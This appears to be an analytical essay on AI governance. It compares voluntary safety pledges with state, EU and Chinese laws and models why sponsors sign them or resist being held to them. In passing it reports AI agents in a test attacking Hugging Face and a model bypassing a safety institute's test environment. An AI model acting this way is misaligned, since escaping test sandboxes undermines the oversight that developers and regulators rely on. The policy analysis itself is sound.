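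OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought they might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of such rules but early-stage teams often could not.

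In September, Newsom responded to the summer's incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a broader bill he vetoed in 2024.

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI that month and sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The front page of his complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging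 Face hack*.

If Bonta wins, a court will have held OpenAI to its assurances about safety without needing the new law. But those assurances were OpenAI's statements about its own practices, and the opening of the complaint doesn't rely on a pledge to a government.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed amendments removed this ban, which was the closest provision in either state to the promise to stop made at Seoul.

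Illinois went further in July 2026, with a law that Hecht, Vitek and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, describe as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The law also requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million per violation. The Illinois House passed it unanimously in May, so the Hugging Face attack can't have been the reason.

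The Illinois law makes the White House accord harder to evaluate. The six companies that signed the accord in September promised to hire outside auditors, but Illinois had already made audits compulsory for developers of large enough models. If Google or OpenAI hires an auditor by 31 December, the accord may have influenced when the company did so more than whether it did.

### Europe's voluntary code for compulsory duties

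The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act sets out these duties in a few sentences and leaves the details to codes of practice.

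The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework with risk levels and safeguards, gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and generally has qualified outsiders evaluate the model. Companies don't always have to publish these documents, so the public may see less than it does in California.

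The safety chapter includes a version of the promise to stop. A signatory agrees to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The company still writes the criteria, but it must explain them to a regulator that can question them. Anthropic signed the code before it removed the pause from its own policy. The revised policy is compatible with the code only as long as Anthropic can justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable.

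Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that refuse are still bound by the Act. If a company signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it is following the code. Companies that don't sign must show that they meet the same duties in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may face more requests for information. A signatory that departs from the code doesn't commit an offence by doing so, but it would have to show that it still complied with the Act.

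The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, from August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

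Meta refused to sign the code but signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, none of which a regulator can use to judge it. It behaved like the governments in Hathaway's study that ratified the Torture Convention but rejected its complaints procedure. Mistral, by contrast, signed the code but never published the framework it had promised at Seoul, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately.

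For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. California would have to prove several hundred violations to reach a similar sum.

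| | Seoul commitments | California | Illinois | EU Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and update it yearly | Give it to the AI Office |
| Outside assessment | Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Explain how the company uses outsiders | Independent audit every year | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
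| Promise to stop | Yes, at the company's own thresholds | Only if the company's framework contains one | Not among the main requirements | Yes, for signatories, by the company's own criteria |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

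European law may have a gap similar to California's. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Under the code, signatories should manage risks throughout a model's life, but a company could argue that the Commission can't enforce this before a release.

### Did the pledges prepare the laws or limit them?

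Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments lead to law by showing legislators that a practice is workable. California's records support this better than any other case so far. In SB 53, the legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. The office of Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" (Senator Wiener's office).

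Anthropic made the same argument when it endorsed the bill. It said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did, and that competition might otherwise push companies to disclose less. A company that has kept a burdensome promise has good reason to want its rivals bound by it too.

Neither the finding nor Wiener's statement mentions Seoul or the White House, but the Seoul deadline probably led several companies to write the frameworks that the legislature was describing, and so had some influence on the form of the law. The summit can't have created the demand for a law, because Wiener had introduced SB 1047 three months earlier, in February 2024.

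SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire independent auditors. Newsom vetoed it after strong objections from the industry. SB 53 stayed much closer to the frameworks companies had already published, and its first version passed the state Senate 37–0. The frameworks seem to have made a narrow law easier to pass. They may also have made it harder to push for stricter rules, an effect that modest environmental programmes had in experiments. The evidence for this is weaker, since Newsom's objection in his veto message was to which models SB 1047 covered, and he didn't argue that voluntary commitments were enough.

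Lobbying provides clearer evidence that companies tried to use voluntary agreements in place of law. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature didn't accept this, although SB 53 lets the state recognise equivalent federal standards for reporting incidents.

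In Europe, France, Germany and Italy tried something similar in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. They proposed that the AI Act leave foundation model developers to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They lost, and the Act contains binding duties. EU governments gave final approval on 21 May 2024, the day companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments came too late to influence those duties. The people who drafted the Act's code of practice a year later could draw on frameworks written for Seoul, though they could also have borrowed the same ideas from earlier company policies.

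Attempts to replace a law with a pledge failed in both California and the European Union. Voluntary practice had more influence on what the laws required. California's law is weakest on outside verification and on deciding when to stop, which is also where the companies' promises were weakest.

### The federal countermove

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws while promoting voluntary arrangements of its own. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order calling for a single national policy. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception.

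A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and the Commission has little power to override one. Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the federal ban neither expressly overrides state law nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection. The Commission would have to show that a company couldn't obey both laws, and a formal rule to that effect could take years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that a policy statement can't create new preemption. The theory also barely applies to SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow their plans but doesn't dictate a model's answers. The Commission proposed its statement in July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline.

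IAPP also suggested that the order might serve as a signal that lobbyists could cite when urging states not to legislate. The order didn't stop the states most interested in regulating frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year. Legislators elsewhere may have been more cautious.

Congress could override the states far more easily, but it has repeatedly failed to agree. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years and introduce federal transparency and audit requirements. Hecht and colleagues reported in August that it had stalled. If Congress or the courts instead removed the state laws without replacing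 them, American developers would be left mostly with their pledges. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to avoid regulating AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes Newsom considering a new set of AI bills in the last days of September 2026, while AI executives were in Washington endorsing self-regulation. The executives signed the White House accord exactly one year after Newsom signed SB 53.

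For now, California's law could make parts of that accord enforceable. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their internal governance and use of outside assessors. If a signatory writes the accord's auditor and board committee into its framework as firm commitments, it will have to keep them or publish a justification for changing them. California's attorney general could then enforce commitments that the signatory first made to Trump.

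## Why sponsors sign, and why they tolerate or resist being held to it

California may be able to enforce a promise that companies made to President Trump when they signed the White House accord. That risk hasn't stopped them from making more promises. On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published the accord's deadlines, representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies went to Buckingham Palace to launch ten more principles for AI. Governments also keep convening summits, even though the Helsinki Final Act caused the Soviet government years of unexpected trouble.

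### What governments gain

Hosting is a cheap way for a country to gain influence in a field where it has few leading companies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says that Britain can't compete with the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, and has tried to put itself at the centre of the discussion about oversight. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI, quoted in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), thinks that Britain's separation from the two leading powers and the glamour of a palace both help it bring people together.

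A host government also chooses the summit's subject. Csernatoni describes states, international organisations and technology companies competing to set global standards that suit their own interests. When companies signed the Seoul commitments, Rishi Sunak said the commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety" (Holyrood's *Global tech companies agree on 'historic' AI safety commitments*). A government that wants to set global standards can succeed if other countries copy the text, even if the text changes nothing at home.

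Investment was a more obvious motive for India, which expected $200 billion around the time of its summit. Alliance politics can encourage or discourage signing. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement, and some American allies hesitated to sign the military text in A Coruña without the United States.

Governments also sponsor pledges in place of laws, some to avoid regulation and others to fill in until a law is ready. The Trump administration opposed regulation, and the accord let it respond to a summer of AI incidents without regulating. The Biden administration said it wanted a law and used the 2023 commitments as a stopgap while Congress had none ready. The two pledges look similar on paper, but a government that wants a law should welcome a legislator who quotes its pledge in support of a bill.

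### What companies gain

Companies most readily admit to wanting public trust. The seventeen Chinese companies behind the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) said that such promises are "key to earning the trust of the global community". Another motive is influence over later rules. A company that helps to write a pledge can steer it towards the company's existing practices, and if legislators later copy the pledge, rivals will bear most of the cost of catching up.

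The third motive is assurance that rivals will accept the same costs. Wildeford describes AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to test carefully. Testing costs a company 4, and each company that tests raises public trust in the whole industry, which is worth 3 to each of them. If both test, each ends up with 6 − 4 = 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one tests, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 and its rival gets 3. So each company skips the tests, and both get 0 instead of 2.

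A pledge to test changes nothing here unless breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a company that breaks its pledge loses 2 in reputation. If its rival tests, skipping the tests yields 3 − 2 = 1, which is worse than the 2 from testing. If its rival also skips them, skipping yields −2, which is worse than the −1 from testing, so both companies test. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, so modest public embarrassment might work, but somebody has to notice the breach.

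### A simple model of signing

A sponsor should sign a text if

*B* > *p* × *C*

where *B* is the benefit of signing compared with refusing, *p* is the probability that someone will hold the sponsor to the text, and *C* is what that would cost the sponsor. The table applies this to three imaginary governments, in arbitrary units. The specific text has a larger benefit because a definite promise is more impressive.

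| | Vague text | Specific text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of signing (*B*) | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of being held to it (*p*) | 5% | 50% |
| Country with no AI developers (*C* = 5) | Expected cost 0.25, signs | Expected cost 2.5, signs |
| Country with a few (*C* = 10) | Expected cost 0.5, signs | Expected cost 5, signs |
| Leading AI power (*C* = 40) | Expected cost 2, signs | Expected cost 20, refuses |

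A government signs whenever its cost is below *B* ÷ *p*, which is 80 for the vague text and 12 for the specific one. The specific text therefore has fewer signatories and loses the country whose conduct matters most. That country would sign the specific text only if the benefit of signing rose from 6 to more than 20.

This is roughly what happened in 2026, when the United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration but did not join the more specific Finnish-Norwegian call. Drafters who want many signatures have a reason to lower *p*, and they can do it by adding "where appropriate". The Bletchley Declaration applies that phrase both to classifying risks and to cooperating on codes of conduct. Since each government decides what is appropriate, nobody else can easily show that it has fallen short.

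The model treats a sponsor as one person with fixed interests, which is often wrong. Some signers believe in the pledge and want it to restrain their own colleagues later, so for them *C* is small or even negative. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy before any government set it a deadline, which is hard to explain by the prestige of a summit.

Elections also separate the people who enjoy *B* from those who bear *C*. Sunak announced the Bletchley testing agreement eight months before his party lost power, so most of the work of implementing it fell to Labour. Sponsors can also misjudge *p*. The Politburo accepted Helsinki's human rights language believing that *p* was close to zero, and a model that assumes sponsors estimate *p* accurately would not have predicted the well-known backfire that followed.

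### China's commitments and who could use them

The model can be tested in China, where *p* is unusually low, at least for independent domestic groups. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released the commitments quoted above, signed by Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, among others. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their models' limits, and research the risks of newer systems such as agents.

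Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the Chinese companies' commitments so close in wording to the Seoul commitments that he thinks Seoul directly inspired them. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. The largest difference between the two sets of commitments is that the Chinese companies did not promise to stop at a danger threshold. They agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have seen a promise to stop as too restrictive, because it wanted AI to lift the economy and was still repairing its reputation after its earlier crackdown on technology firms.

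The Chinese state is much better placed to hold these companies to their word than campaigners, opposition politicians or courts in China are. The alliance works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the ministry's research institute, CAICT, announced the commitments. A company that ignored them would risk annoying its regulator. So *p* may be quite high for a Chinese company, but only for the promises the government cares about. It may be close to zero for the Chinese government itself if it fails to supervise the companies.

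Singer gives one precedent for these pledges having consequences. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that later formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The route from promise to law was shorter than in California, but it is weaker evidence that the promise caused the law, because people close to the ministry were involved at both stages and may have planned the regulation from the start.

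More pledges have followed. In July 2025 CAICT and several partners released an expanded framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to implement it. A year later the country's internet association published a pact on AI agents and personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November 2026 twenty organisations led by CAICT launched a convention on agents with eight measures, from security defences to wider access (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)).

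By then the government had already acted on agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a May policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard. The November convention therefore looks more like a way to organise companies around official policy than an attempt to avoid regulation.

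China also has audiences abroad to worry about. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer sees this as part of a habit of first giving international ideas a Chinese origin. In July 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* that calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that Beijing backed its counterpart to the Western institutes mainly to take part in the global discussion. In 2026 China founded WAICO, an AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and describes the organisation's purpose as providing infrastructure and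 skills for poorer countries.

These texts could still be used against their sponsors. Asia Society notes public reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced models just as President Xi was again promoting open source and AI as a public good. A WAICO member that lost access could quote him to object, though it might hesitate because it joined to get Chinese technology and has little to bargain with.

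Foreigners can also check Chinese companies in a way they cannot check OpenAI, because many Chinese developers release their models' weights and anyone with enough computing power can test them without permission. The Standard reports that researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. The finding embarrassed Moonshot but did not show that it had broken a commitment, since it was not among the seventeen companies that signed in 2024.

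### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III hosted about thirty people from the AI industry at Dumfries House, a Scottish country house. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* said the plan came as Britain's formal channels on AI were faltering. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks over the autumn. It published the resulting Dumfries House Principles on 4 December at a palace reception that Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended. The British government was therefore close to the text but did not write it.

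Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings, most of which would be hard to disagree with, such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Some of the detail beneath them is more specific. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts. The National quotes a line saying that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) adds that humans must make decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care, that human approval must be more than a formality, and that red lines on bioweapons and self-replicating AI should require international agreement.

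Reports differ on whether the companies signed anything. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the guidelines were "developed with" them. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says participants from the companies "contributed to the development" of the principles. Freedom Bunker reports that none formally signed, and that royal sources cited the companies' help with drafting and their presence at the reception as proof of support.

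For a company, this text is close to ideal. The company shares a stage with a king and a prime minister, and if anyone later accuses it of a breach, it can answer that it never signed. Nobody monitors compliance with the principles, and Ditchley says their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Microsoft and Amazon took part, although neither had signed the White House accord, which included outside auditors, two months earlier. That fits the model, but they might have had other reasons for not signing the accord.

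Thesis9 argues that the principles have value because campaigners and journalists can quote them back at the companies. The line on killing may be the best one to quote. A few weeks into Trump's second term, Google dropped its promise to keep AI out of weapons (Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)). Its AI laboratory has now helped to write a text that would allow AI in weapons as long as a person really makes the decision to kill. This promise is much weaker than the one Google dropped, but a critic could still cite it against a system in which the human merely clicks to approve.

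Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to ratify a more demanding text, a global agreement on AI, at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. If the companies' representatives support the King's principles and then lobby against an agreement that contains them, their earlier support will at least make their position awkward.

### Seven ways to respond

When someone invokes a text, its sponsor can respond in several ways, and the table gives one example of each. Some of these sponsors had other reasons for acting as they did. The British government, for instance, renamed its institute without anyone having to invoke a text.

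| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after the press reported that it was missing |
| Reinterpret | OpenAI said that the safeguards in its framework applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods |
| Rename or redirect the institution | Britain turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias |
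| Withhold monitoring | Britain and South Korea list the companies that signed at Seoul but not which of them published a framework |
| Decline the next text | The United States endorsed the first two summit texts on military AI and refused the third |
| Withdraw | Google deleted its promise on weapons and surveillance |
| Punish those who invoke it | The Soviet Union imprisoned members of the Moscow Helsinki Group |

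A vague text is easy to reinterpret, so sponsors rarely need to go further. They withdraw promises that are too clear to reinterpret. Google's pledge had named weapons and surveillance, so it could not have been read to allow a weapons contract. Withholding monitoring is the hardest response to object to, because it involves no visible act or statement that critics could cite.

Punishing people who complain requires power over them and tends to publicise the complaint. Democratic governments and companies can use milder forms of punishment. Wildeford notes that Google dismissed employees who protested against its Israeli contract, which critics saw as a retreat from the 2018 pledge. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is a different case, because the company was defending its own contract terms and had not invoked a government pledge.

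### When tolerance pays

A sponsor should tolerate scrutiny when the same commitment hurts its rivals more. Suppose that being held to a promise harms a company by 10 units, but holding its competitors to it benefits the company by 15. If monitors catch half of all breaches, the company gains 0.5 × (15 − 10) = 2.5 on average. If they catch every breach, it gains 5, so it should want more monitoring, even of itself.

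The United States was in this position after Helsinki. Civil rights groups cited its own commitments against it, but American officials kept supporting the review process because the Soviet Union had far more to lose from the same text. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 follows similar reasoning, since the law required both Anthropic and its competitors to follow their own frameworks. This reasoning holds only if rivals are bound too. According to Freedom Bunker, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued at Dumfries House that safe deployment was each company's own responsibility and not a matter for a coordinated pause. A company that holds that view has less to gain from enforcing a shared promise.

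A government may also tolerate a text that will mostly bind its successor, because a party that expects to lose an election gets the credit now and leaves its opponents to keep the commitments. But the successor can usually drop them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, while Britain's testing institute survived a change of governing party, though under a new name. An organisation with staff and a budget seems to bind a successor better than a document does, but two cases are too few to be sure.

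Sponsors also tolerate complaints that are easy to satisfy. Google gave up little by naming three private testers to a magazine. Postponing every release until outside testers had finished would have been a larger concession, and Google did not offer to do that.

### Does accountability make sponsors promise less?

If breaking a promise becomes expensive, a careful sponsor can either keep the promise or make a smaller one. Suppose a company is 90% sure that it will hire an auditor by the end of the year, and that missing the date would bring a lawsuit costing $20 million. Writing "we will hire an auditor" has an expected cost of 10% of $20 million, or $2 million, while writing "we aim to" costs almost nothing. Unless customers value the firmer wording at more than $2 million, the company will choose the softer one. It will probably hire the auditor in either case, so liability will have changed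 the wording of its commitment but not its conduct.

Several episodes look like this. Countries with the worst records of torture joined the Torture Convention but stayed away from its complaints procedure, and Meta similarly signed the American pledges but not the European code. Less than two months after California's penalties for breaking a framework took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under the White House accord, the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the deadlines. Each episode has another possible explanation. Meta objected to legal uncertainty, Anthropic blamed its competitors, and a board committee meeting may be hard to schedule in January.

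Some evidence points the other way. Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories to the European code, even though a regulator could question them under it. In the model's terms, the AI Act raised *B* by making refusal unpleasant. OpenAI also endorsed the Dumfries House Principles while Florida, California and several other states were suing it over its public statements. The lawsuits evidently did not deter it from speaking publicly, though they may help explain why it was comfortable with principles that nobody signed.

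Defenders of strict accountability reply that the lost promises were worth little anyway. Suppose fifteen companies promise to "prioritise" outside testing and one of them changes what it does. If a stricter regime led only five to promise, in plain words, and three of them changed, the government would have ten fewer signatures to announce, but three times as many companies would change.

This reply is convincing for texts like the New Delhi Declaration, but less so for companies' detailed voluntary promises. No government could enforce Anthropic's 2023 policy, yet the company says the policy forced staff to build safeguards. If California's penalties had existed in 2023, Anthropic might have written a policy that carried less legal risk, and its staff might not have built some of those safeguards. Nobody can measure how many such promises companies now decide not to make.

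How much a company gains by promising less depends on whether its legal duty comes from the promise. In California a company can reduce its obligations by writing a less demanding framework. In Illinois it must have an annual audit whatever it has promised, so it gains little by promising less. An injured person could also sue for negligence without pointing to any pledge. Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on three situations in which an AI developer could already be liable: careless development, such as building a system that creates a destructive computer worm; a system that pursues its goals in harmful ways; and a failure to guard against misuse.
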